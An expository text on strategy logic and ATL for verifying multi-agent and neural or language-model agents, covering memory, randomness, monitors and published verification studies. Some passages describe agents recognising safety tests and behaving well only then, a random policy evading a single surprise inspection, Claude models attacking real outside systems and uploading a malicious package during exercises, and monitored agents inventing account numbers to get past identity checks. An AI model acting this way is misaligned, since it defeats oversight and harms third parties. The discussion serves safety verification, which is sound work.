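In the original version of Strategy Logic, temporal operators may appear only once every agent has a strategy, which leaves a single path. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (Knight and Maubert, 2019) lets some agents remain without a strategy. This produces a tree of possible paths, and a formula can require a property to hold on some path or on all of them. The paper also adds an operator that removes an agent's strategy, and a further extension lets a formula require a strategy to be uniform or memoryless. A specification can then state its exact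 assumptions about each agent's information and memory.

Strategy logic can also assign the same strategy to two agents, which matters when a company runs several copies of one model. In the example of the two maintenance agents, which crash a server if both restart it at the same time, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ¬crash is true because one agent can restart server A and the other server B. But ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(1, x)(2, x)G ¬crash, which gives both agents the same strategy x, is false because after the same history they restart the same server. ATL therefore overestimates what identical agents can do if they cannot tell which copy they are. The language model agents that all sent their jobs to the same server are an example.

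### Narrowing "some policy"

A claim that some policy could achieve a goal may be true only because of a policy that nobody would ever build. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) defines ATL relative to a set Δ of permitted strategies, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that some joint strategy in Δ ensures ψ. The ordinary versions of ATL are special cases in which Δ contains, for instance, all strategies with perfect recall and perfect information, or only those that respect partial information.

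Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, derive the permitted strategies from the agents' programs. Their agents have goals and a library of plans, each giving an action for reaching a goal under some condition. An agent may use only strategies that always follow one of its plans towards a current goal. In one example, two players compete to bring a piece of gold to a depot. The player nearer the gold can force a win if it has plans for moving, collecting and depositing. If it lacks the plans for collecting, its opponent may win.

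Yadav and Sardina propose checking whether a coalition that could physically achieve a task can also achieve it with its own plans and goals. If it can't, the agents need to be changed rather than the environment.

For a language model, Δ could be the set of policies that different prompts produce. The formula would then mean that some prompt makes the agents succeed. Nobody can list this set for a large model, so in practice one can find a prompt that works but cannot prove that no such prompt exists.

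### Hidden state as memory

Many trained agents have a hidden state, so their actions depend on more than the current observation. The transitions to delete from a given state of the model can therefore change between visits. Adding the hidden state to the model solves this.

Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, describes an agent with limited memory as a small machine. It has a finite set M of memory states, one of which is the initial one, and two functions:

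- act(m, o) gives the agent's action if its memory is m and it observes o;
- update(m, o) gives its memory in the next step.

The variant of the repair example in which the flag disappears before D acts shows how this works. D can solve the problem with two memory states, called 1 and 2:

| D observes | Action | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| flag 1 | wait | 1 |
| flag 2 | wait | 2 |
| no flag, time to apply a fix (u1 or u2) | the fix whose number is in memory | unchanged |
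| anything else | wait | unchanged |

In the product of the game and this machine, a state is a pair (q, m) of a game state and a memory state. A transition leads from (q, m) to (q′, m′) if two conditions hold, where o is D's observation in q:

- m′ = update(m, o);
- the other agents have actions that, together with D's action act(m, o), lead from q to q′.

If D's memory starts as 1, the game can reach four pairs just before the fix:

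| | Memory 1 | Memory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u1 (fault 1) | fix 1 → ok | fix 2 → down |
| u2 (fault 2) | fix 1 → down | fix 2 → ok |

D no longer has any choices in the product, but T does. If T also follows the policy "match", the game can reach only (u1, 1) and (u2, 2), and both lead to ok. So these two policies repair the service, and an ordinary search through all paths is enough to check this.

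With several agents, each state of the product includes a memory state for every agent, so two agents with ten bits of memory each multiply the number of game states by about a million.

### Who sees the hidden state?

Only D can see D's memory, so in the product D can tell (u1, 1) from (u1, 2) but not from (u2, 1). T sees the fault and the flag but not D's memory, so it cannot tell (u1, 1) from (u1, 2). T had perfect information in the original game but does not have it in the product.

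T can often work out what D remembers, because T saw everything D saw. But this requires knowing D's policy. If T came from another company, it might not know whether D records flags at all.

If a modeller instead assumes perfect information in the product, every agent can read every other agent's hidden state. This exaggerates what a coalition can do when its plan depends on predicting another agent's memory. The assumption is again cautious when the goal is to establish limits on an attacker's power.

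The modeller must also decide what counts as an agent's memory and what counts as its environment. If an agent keeps notes in a file that other agents can read or change, the file belongs in the game state, and editing it must be one of the modelled actions. Otherwise the model omits a way to influence the agent.

### Real hidden states

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. At each step, a function takes the agent's observation and hidden state and returns an action and a new hidden state. A path records the environment's states and the agents' hidden states, and a requirement must hold on every path. Since all policies are fixed, the paper uses LTL and needs no coalition operators.

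A neural network's hidden state is a list of numbers, so the product is infinite in theory. On a real computer it is finite but far too large to list. For example, 256 numbers of 16 bits each have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible combinations.

Most of these combinations never occur. Even in the small product above, only 15 of the 22 pairs can be reached from the start. If T follows "match", (u1, 2) cannot be reached, and a checker that treated it as possible would report a failure that cannot happen. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) criticise earlier methods for this kind of false alarm. They prove that computing exactly how much of the reachable hidden state leads to unwanted behaviour is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all solutions of an NP problem.

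Whether "some policy could do it" also depends on how much memory the agent has. Vester describes games in which an agent has to wait for exactly k rounds and then act, although all rounds after the first look the same. An agent with k memory states can do this, but one with k − 1 cannot, because one of its memory states recurs before the right moment and from then on the agent repeats its earlier actions.

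Vester proved that model checking with partial information remains decidable if the specification limits each agent to k memory states. The problem is then in the same complexity class as for memoryless agents. If agents may have any finite amount of memory, model checking is undecidable for three or more agents, as it is with perfect recall. Some coalitions need infinite memory to reach their goal. A memory bound is the natural choice for trained agents because their memory is limited.

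### Why a perfect-information "cannot" covers every memory

A limit on power is easier to establish. Suppose a model checker that assumes perfect information finds that ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad is true. Then no deterministic policies of A's members can force the bad outcome, however much memory they have:

1. An agent's hidden state depends only on how it started and on what the agent has observed since.
2. What the agent has observed depends only on the states the system has been in.
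3. The agent's action is therefore a function of the history of global states, which is a strategy with perfect information and perfect recall.
4. If such policies could force the bad outcome, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F bad would be true.

Under perfect information, memory doesn't change which ATL formulas are true, so the fast backward algorithm is enough. Its answer applies even to a network with billions of memory states, without the algorithm having to check any of those states.

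The same is not true of a "cannot" that the checker derived for memoryless agents with partial information. In the variant with the disappearing flag, one bit of memory is enough to make the "cannot" false.

The argument also requires that the model include every action and every channel through which information reaches the agents. In the game with two servers, agent 1 cannot force a crash because both agents choose at the same time. If agent 1 can read agent 2's plan in a shared log before acting, it can force one by restarting the same server. If a coding agent has a password that the modeller didn't know about, a proof that the modelled agent cannot delete the database does not apply to the actual agent.

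### Random policies

Language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so the same input can lead to different actions. This affects all three questions.

Requiring success on every path is too strict a test of what the agents actually do. Suppose T always raises the matching flag and D applies the right fix with probability 0.99. Then F ok fails on some path, so the guarantee is false, just as it would be if D always failed. The probability of success is more informative. It is 99% for one incident and about 37% for getting all of a hundred independent incidents right. Deleting impossible transitions also helps little if a model gives almost every output some small probability.

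If we ask what agents "could" do, random choice may achieve something that no deterministic strategy guarantees. For example, D restores the service with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin.

A proof that agents cannot guarantee an outcome can be almost worthless if they can act randomly. In the repeated matching game from an earlier section, no deterministic strategy is certain to win, but tossing a coin each round wins with probability 1. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes this game as a snowball fight, in which player 1 throws at one of two windows while player 2 stands behind one of them.

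In a second game, player 2 has only one snowball, and player 1 hides behind a hill and wants to run home. Player 1 loses if it runs in the same round as player 2 throws, but can go home safely if player 2 throws before it runs. No strategy gets player 1 home with certainty, or even with probability 1. But if player 1 runs with a small probability p in each round, it gets home with probability at least 1 − p.

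The same game could describe an agent that wants to take a forbidden action and a reviewer who has time for one surprise inspection. If the agent acts with a probability of 1% in each round, it escapes detection at least 99% of the time. If the reviewer never inspects, the agent waits a hundred rounds on average before acting. If "undetected" means that the agent has taken the action unseen, the formula ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F undetected is true, but it gives the reviewer very little protection.

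De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of success:

| Degree | What the player has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | a strategy that reaches the goal on every path | D restores the service under perfect information |
| Almost sure | a random strategy that reaches it with probability 1 | throwing snowballs at two windows |
| Limit sure | for every ε > 0, a random strategy that reaches it with probability above 1 − ε | running home, or evading one inspection |

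⟨⟨A⟩⟩F covers only the sure case. For finite games with perfect information, de Alfaro and colleagues give algorithms that find the sure states in linear time and the almost-sure and limit-sure states in quadratic time. Anyone who needs a limit on an agent's power can therefore check the stricter requirement that the agent is not even limit sure to succeed. If this holds, the probability of success that the agent can guarantee against every opponent is at most some fixed number below 1. Treating a coalition as one player is cautious here because it lets the members share their coin tosses.

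Randomness makes no such difference if agents take turns and see everything. When a coalition in such a game cannot force its goal, the other agents have a strategy that always prevents it, so no random policy can guarantee the coalition even a small chance of success. For example, if D always applies the wrong fix, T alone has no policy that gives the service any chance of recovery.

### A policy may see more than the modeller assumed

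Uniform strategies are only as realistic as the indistinguishability relation behind them. For a trained agent, the modeller has to guess which differences in its input can affect its actions, and the guess can be wrong in two ways:

| Mistake | "Some policy can" | "No policy can" |
|---|---|---|
| The model merges states that the agent can tell apart. | still correct | may be wrong |
| The model separates states that the agent cannot tell apart. | may be wrong | still correct |

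The reason is the same as for the one-way transfer from partial to perfect information, and the table likewise applies to goals without further coalition operators.

Safety tests often assume that an agent can't distinguish a test from real use. For example, a developer may test an agent in a simulated company and assume that it would act the same way in a real one. The developer's model then treats the two situations as indistinguishable to the agent. But the agent can sometimes recognise a test from invented names, an unusually tidy file system or a missing message history. A policy may behave well when it detects these signs and badly when it doesn't. Such a policy isn't uniform in the developer's model, because it acts differently in situations that the model treats as indistinguishable. The model therefore excludes the behaviour that the test was meant to find.

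One can test the assumption by giving the agent pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspicious detail and comparing how often it takes each action. A clear difference shows that the policy distinguishes the two states. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the detail may affect the agent's actions only later or when combined with something else.

### A policy may act on a false belief

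An agent can also be wrong about which state it is in. The relation ∼ₐ cannot represent this error because it is an equivalence relation, so every state is indistinguishable from itself and the agent always considers the actual state possible. The earlier proof that subjective ability implies objective ability relied on this fact. An agent with a false belief may have a strategy that works in every state it considers possible but fails in the actual one.

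In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

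A modeller could represent such a case by replacing ∼ₐ with a relation that lets the agent rule out the actual state, but would still have to keep what the agent believes separate from what it can observe. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Other instances of the model were much more likely to read the same outputs as signs of a real system when they saw them without the preceding context, so lack of information was not the main problem.

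It is not even certain that the model held the false belief. Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from several points. Clearer signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had first explained the incidents by what the models believed, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said. The product construction needs only a description of what a policy does with each input, which is easier to test than a description of its beliefs.

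In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, but in most of the reruns it continued. The original run alone would have made its policy look much better than it was.

### New prompts and new training

An answer to the "does" question applies to one policy, so if D's developers retrain it, they have to build a new product and repeat the check. In Anthropic's simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before acting, these models always stated that the environment was simulated, which was correct this time, so the rates may differ on real systems.

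A changed prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

One way to deal with prompts is to keep the trained network fixed and treat whoever writes the prompt as an agent in the game, whose action is the choice of text. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F ok would then mean that the operator can find instructions that make D succeed. If customers or websites can also put text into D's context, they are agents too, and the operator's instructions have to work whatever they write.

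### What ability claims are still good for

The objection at the start of this section shows that a true ability claim is no evidence that deployed agents will succeed, but developers can still use the claim to decide what to change. If ⟨⟨T, D⟩⟩F ok is true but D still fails, better training may solve the problem. If D receives no flag, no training can raise its guaranteed chance of success above 1/2, so the developers have to give D access to the logs or build a channel from T to D.

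Ability claims also work well as requirements on the system around the agents. "The operator can stop the agents before any harm occurs" should remain true after every policy update, so the check should let the agents outside the coalition do anything the model allows. Fixing their current policies would make the requirement easier to satisfy, but we would have to recheck it after each update.

Claims about what an agent cannot do are the most durable, because they don't depend on what the agent has learned, what it believes or who controls it. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. In the intended environment, "the model cannot reach outside systems" would have been true for every policy, including the ones that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 followed. The real environment had a connection missing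 from its designers' description, so a proof based on that description would have been valid but would have given no protection.

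## What has been verified about systems of neural agents?

A coalition formula describes agents that can choose their actions, but a trained policy makes that choice for its agent. Research on neural agents deals with this in two ways. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) and *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) use neural networks only for perception and leave the choice of action open. Hosseini and colleagues, and Marzari and Marchesini, study networks that also choose the actions, and therefore check what fixed policies do.

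| Study | Learned part | Who has choices | Form of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | perception | two pilots | ATL∗ with a fixed number of steps |
| *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* | perception | all agents and the environment | CTL with a fixed number of steps |
| Hosseini and colleagues | the whole policy, with memory | the environment | LTL |
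| Marzari and Marchesini | the whole policy, with memory | nobody | share of hidden states that lead to a bad action |

### Two aircraft with neural advisers

Akintunde and colleagues call their models neural interpreted systems. Each agent has a neural network that turns the state of the environment into a percept, such as "climb". A hand-written rule then lists the actions the agent may take, given its percept and its private state. A step of the system works as follows:

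1. Each agent chooses one of the actions its rule allows.
2. The joint action changes the environment and the agents' private states.
3. Each agent's network reads the new state and produces a new percept.

The states consist of real numbers, so there are infinitely many, and the problem is undecidable for requirements without a time limit. The specification language therefore fixes the number of steps. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏ p means that coalition A can make p true at step k. Although this language is a fragment of ATL∗, plain ATL can express the same property by repeating ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X k times.

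The tool VENMAS checks such a formula by translating it into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works because the networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A variable that is either 0 or 1 records which case applies, and everything else is linear. A solution to the program gives a permitted starting state from which the requirement fails, so if there is no solution, the requirement holds from every permitted starting state. The translation is exact, but the solver works with rounded numbers and a tolerance of one in a million.

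The test case has two aircraft, each with a version of the experimental collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS. The system advises the pilot once a second on how to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units. If the aircraft does not yet comply with the advisory, the pilot chooses between permitted accelerations. The experiments allow two choices per pilot.

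The coalition operator covers only the pilots' choices, because the networks are fixed. ⟨⟨own⟩⟩Xᵏ safe means that, given the networks' advice, the first pilot can ensure that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after k seconds, whatever permitted accelerations the second pilot chooses. If the formula is true, the advice leaves the first pilot a safe option, but the pilot might not take it.

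At the start, the first aircraft is descending and the second is climbing, each at 5 feet per second, and they will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The table gives running times in seconds for different starting heights of the second aircraft relative to the first. The first number is for a single large program, the second is for many smaller programs solved in parallel, and a dash means more than an hour.

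| Steps | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.34 | 0.04 / 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.53 / 1.67 | 4.17 / 4.07 | 0.16 / 13.6 | 0.16 / 13.9 |
| 3 | 303 / 104 | 994 / – | 0.67 / – | 0.85 / – |
| 4 | – / – | – / – | 3.20 / – | 3.40 / – |
| 5 | – / – | – / – | 9.63 / – | 9.22 / – |

The starting height affects the answer and the running time. At −30 feet, the descending aircraft is above the climbing one, so they are on course to pass through the same height. At 50 and 90 feet, they are moving apart. Akintunde and colleagues believe the single program is faster in these two cases because it can quickly rule out a counterexample, while the smaller programs have an advantage when the search can stop at the first counterexample. Their explanation suggests the guarantee mostly held from 50 and 90 feet and failed from the other two heights.

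They also checked ⟦intruder⟧Xᵏ safe, meaning that the second pilot cannot force an unsafe state after k steps. This requirement is weaker, and checking it with the single program took about the same time in most cases.

The longest check covers only 5 of the 25 seconds, and each formula concerns the separation at one moment, not throughout the manoeuvre. The strategies also need not be uniform, meaning that a pilot may choose different accelerations in global states where the pilot's local state (the aircraft's own climb rate and the latest advisory) is the same. The first pilot's strategy may therefore depend on the other aircraft's exact climb rate, which that pilot does not observe. If a guarantee fails under this definition, it also fails for real pilots, but a guarantee that holds may depend on information they lack.

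### Any number of identical agents

VENMAS works only when the number of agents is known. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* removes this restriction when all the agents are copies of one template. Its main theorem reduces verifying a system with arbitrarily many agents to verifying an abstract system with a bounded number.

The example is a colony that needs a guard. An agent loses some health when it guards and regains health when it rests, but if nobody guards, every agent loses health. A neural network determines whether an agent is willing to guard. A willing agent may guard or rest.

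The model records which actions occurred in each step, but not which agents took them or how many did, so one guard has the same effect as a hundred guards taking the same action. The model therefore can't represent tasks that depend on how many agents take an action, such as a vote or a load that three robots must lift together.

The requirements are written in a version of CTL that can refer to each agent without fixing how many there are. One can check whether an agent stays alive for ten steps on every path or on some path, but not whether three agents can keep the colony alive whatever the others do. In 2016, Kouvaros and Lomuscio had published a method for checking ATL properties of systems with arbitrarily many agents, but their agents had no neural components.

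### Trained policies with memory

In the systems of Hosseini and colleagues, a neural network with a hidden state chooses the actions. Only the environment can vary, for example through wind that pushes a spacecraft off course, so a positive answer means that these particular policies succeed whatever the environment does.

Verifying a requirement over a fixed number of steps is decidable. The tool again uses a mixed-integer linear program, which now also describes how the hidden states change. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the time needed to solve the program can grow exponentially.

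For requirements without a time limit, such as "the pole never falls over", Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case. The undecidability result for coalitions with perfect recall came from the search for a joint strategy. Here the strategies are already fixed, but the environment and the hidden states consist of real numbers, so the system may run forever without repeating a state. The tool can still settle some cases in two ways:

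- To refute "eventually p", it looks for a run that returns to an earlier combination of environment state and hidden states without reaching p. The environment can then repeat this loop forever.
- To prove "always p", it looks for a set of states that contains every starting state, that the system can never leave, and in which p is always true.

Before it solves an exact program, the tool tries a faster method that tracks only a lower and an upper limit for each number. Hosseini and colleagues give a small network that shows what this can miss. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it computes:

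- y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- new memory z = max(0, old z + y₁ − y₂), starting from z = 0

y₁ is never larger than y₂, so z always stays at 0, which the exact method can prove. The fast method uses separate limits for y₁ and y₂, which allow y₁ to be as large as 1 while y₂ is as small as 0. Under those limits z could grow by 1 in every step, so after three steps the method cannot rule out that z has reached 3.

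The first benchmark is a cart that has to keep a pole upright. The tool proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. A policy with a single layer of 16 units failed for every permitted angle. Two of the four checks on a policy with a single layer of 32 units reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds. These results apply to a simplified version of the physics, because the tool replaces trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations.

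In another benchmark, a spacecraft lands in the wind with a policy of two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement is that it tilts by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps. The table compares the running times in seconds with those of two earlier methods:

| Steps | Method from 2019 | Method from 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
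| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | no answer | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | no answer | 1,392 | 396 |

The new method is far faster than the 2023 method for the first few steps, where tracking limits is enough. At ten steps it is about 3.5 times as fast, and its running time still rises steeply as steps are added.

In the multi-agent benchmark, two or four agents should spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays at one, and whether it keeps coming back to one, over at most nine steps. The time needed for the check grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

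According to the published labels, the first requirement held and the second failed. This cannot be right, because with these time limits an agent that stays at a landmark also counts as returning to one, so the labels were probably swapped. Either way, both requirements concern what one agent does while all policies are fixed, so checking them does not show what a group could achieve with other policies.

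### Estimates instead of proofs

Marzari and Marchesini accept some uncertainty in return for speed. They fix a situation, such as an agent standing next to an obstacle, and estimate how many of the hidden states that the agent could have there would make it choose a bad action. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has four steps:

1. During training, record the agent's hidden states together with the situations in which they occurred.
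2. Train a classifier to predict whether a hidden state can occur in a given situation.
3. Generate random hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on these and count how often it chooses a bad action.

By a standard statistical bound, getting within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ requires n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) sampled hidden states. For a margin of 2 percentage points and a 0.05% chance of exceeding it, this is about 10,400. The total margin of error also includes the classifier's error rate and the uncertainty in measuring that rate.

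Marzari and Marchesini tested ten trained policies for each task. In the navigation tasks, a bad action is one that leads to a collision. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents stand in front of a box, and any action other than pushing is bad. The baseline uses the same classifier to compute the share exactly. The estimates have 99% confidence.

| Task | Size of hidden state | Baseline | Estimate |
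|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% in 216 seconds | 1.42% ± 1.0 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% ± 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 grid | 12 | no answer in 45 minutes | 0.79% ± 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 grid | 16 | not applicable | 1.18% ± 1.76 |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 grid | 32 | not applicable | 1.73% ± 2.12 |

With the classifier, each estimate took less than 0.05 seconds. Without it, random sampling gave 24% for the smallest grid, because most of the sampled hidden states could never occur. This is the same kind of false alarm as in the small network above.

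In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero. In the 16 × 16 grid, it could also be over 3%. Measuring such small shares with a sampling error of 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence would take about 265 million accepted hidden states and an almost perfect classifier.

The percentages are also not the probability that an agent will fail in use, because every accepted hidden state counts equally, even if it rarely occurs. The result depends on how well the training runs covered the hidden states that can arise later, and the statistical bound does not guarantee good coverage. For two agents, the method checks each one separately and reports the worse result. If each fails in 2% of its hidden states, the reported figure is 2%, although the chance that at least one of them fails may be higher.

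### The language model as an unconstrained component

The networks in these studies each have at most a few hundred hidden units, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. One way to avoid this problem of scale is to leave the language model's internals out of the check and model the program around it, which calls tools, stores notes and asks people for approval. This program often has a manageable number of control states. In each state, the modeller lets the language model choose any action the program permits, which gives an ordinary finite model.

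If D from the repair example is a language model, and the program applies a fix only after a human reviewer has approved it, a model checker can prove that no fix takes effect without approval. The proof holds for every language model and every prompt because the check covers every permitted choice. For the same reason, a perfect-information "cannot" does not depend on an agent's memory.

The method is much less useful for showing that agents will succeed. An unconstrained D might never propose a fix, so "the service recovers" is false on some path even if the actual language model almost always repairs the service. The finite model also has to include the details that matter. If it records only that D called a tool for deleting files, then deleting a temporary file and deleting the customer database are the same action in the model.

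Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen of them use temporal logic. One of the systems they cover, AgentProof, analyses workflow graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. The analysis requires a workflow fixed in advance, but many agents decide their next steps as they go.

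One can use LTL or CTL to prove that nothing bad happens whatever anyone does, but not to prove that the reviewer can block every fix or that T and D can complete a repair even if the network operator is unhelpful.

### Checking actions and messages while agents run

Many systems use a monitor to check each of an agent's actions just before it takes effect. This also works for agents that plan as they go, but the monitor cannot examine actions the agent has not yet proposed.

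Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which such a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by two open-weight models carrying out customer transactions. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, they often invented account numbers to get past identity checks and kept trying. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study in one kind of setting.

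A monitor that blocks every unsafe action makes G safe true on all paths. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ safe U done may also be true, which means that the agent has a strategy for staying safe until the task is done. But neither formula ensures that the agent's policy will finish the task safely.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) use software to check messages between agents at runtime. The software compares each message with the rules of the negotiation, such as whose turn it is, before the other agent receives it. It is designed for Agent2Agent, a common standard for communication between agents that specifies how messages travel but does not ensure that a negotiation follows sensible rules.

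Two language models were tested in 30 trials per condition. Both always reached an agreement with a structured protocol, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. With so few trials, these differences amount to one or two negotiations. Checking the messages also made the outcomes vary less.

A second experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Whatever the others bid, a bidder can never do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did this in every trial. The other usually came close but bid the exact value in only 3.3% of trials. The item still always went to the bidder who valued it most. The theorem about the auction describes a strategy available to every bidder, but only the experiment could show which models follow it.

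### No ATL check of language-model agents so far

No published study appears to have model-checked an ATL formula on a system of language-model agents. Albayaydh and Zhao write that, to their knowledge, nobody has connected this kind of model checking with negotiation protocols for such agents. Dantas and colleagues note that questions about coalitions need ATL, but that the two verifiers they discuss in this context do not use it. They consider the perfect-information version of ATL the least suitable for language-model agents.

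Aruta and colleagues use language models to write ATL formulas, and another project uses one to propose strategies, but the language model is not an agent in the system being tested in either case. The automated defenders that Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli checked with ATL∗AS follow hand-written rules.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies coalitions of language-model agents, but in the everyday sense of alliances, and examines whether agents form stable groups, which no member would rather leave for another. In 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, 73% of the results were stable with a special prompting method and 42% with ordinary prompts. Stability doesn't show that a group can guarantee anything, and agents may never form a group that could guarantee a result.

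The existing workflow models would be a natural starting point for an ATL check. Each language model would become a separate agent, and the modeller would record which messages and tool outputs it receives. Perfect recall is often the more realistic assumption, since an agent's context usually contains what it has seen so far, but it makes the check undecidable for coalitions in general. Many workflows limit the number of steps, which makes the check decidable, and an exhaustive search may be feasible for a small workflow with a short limit.
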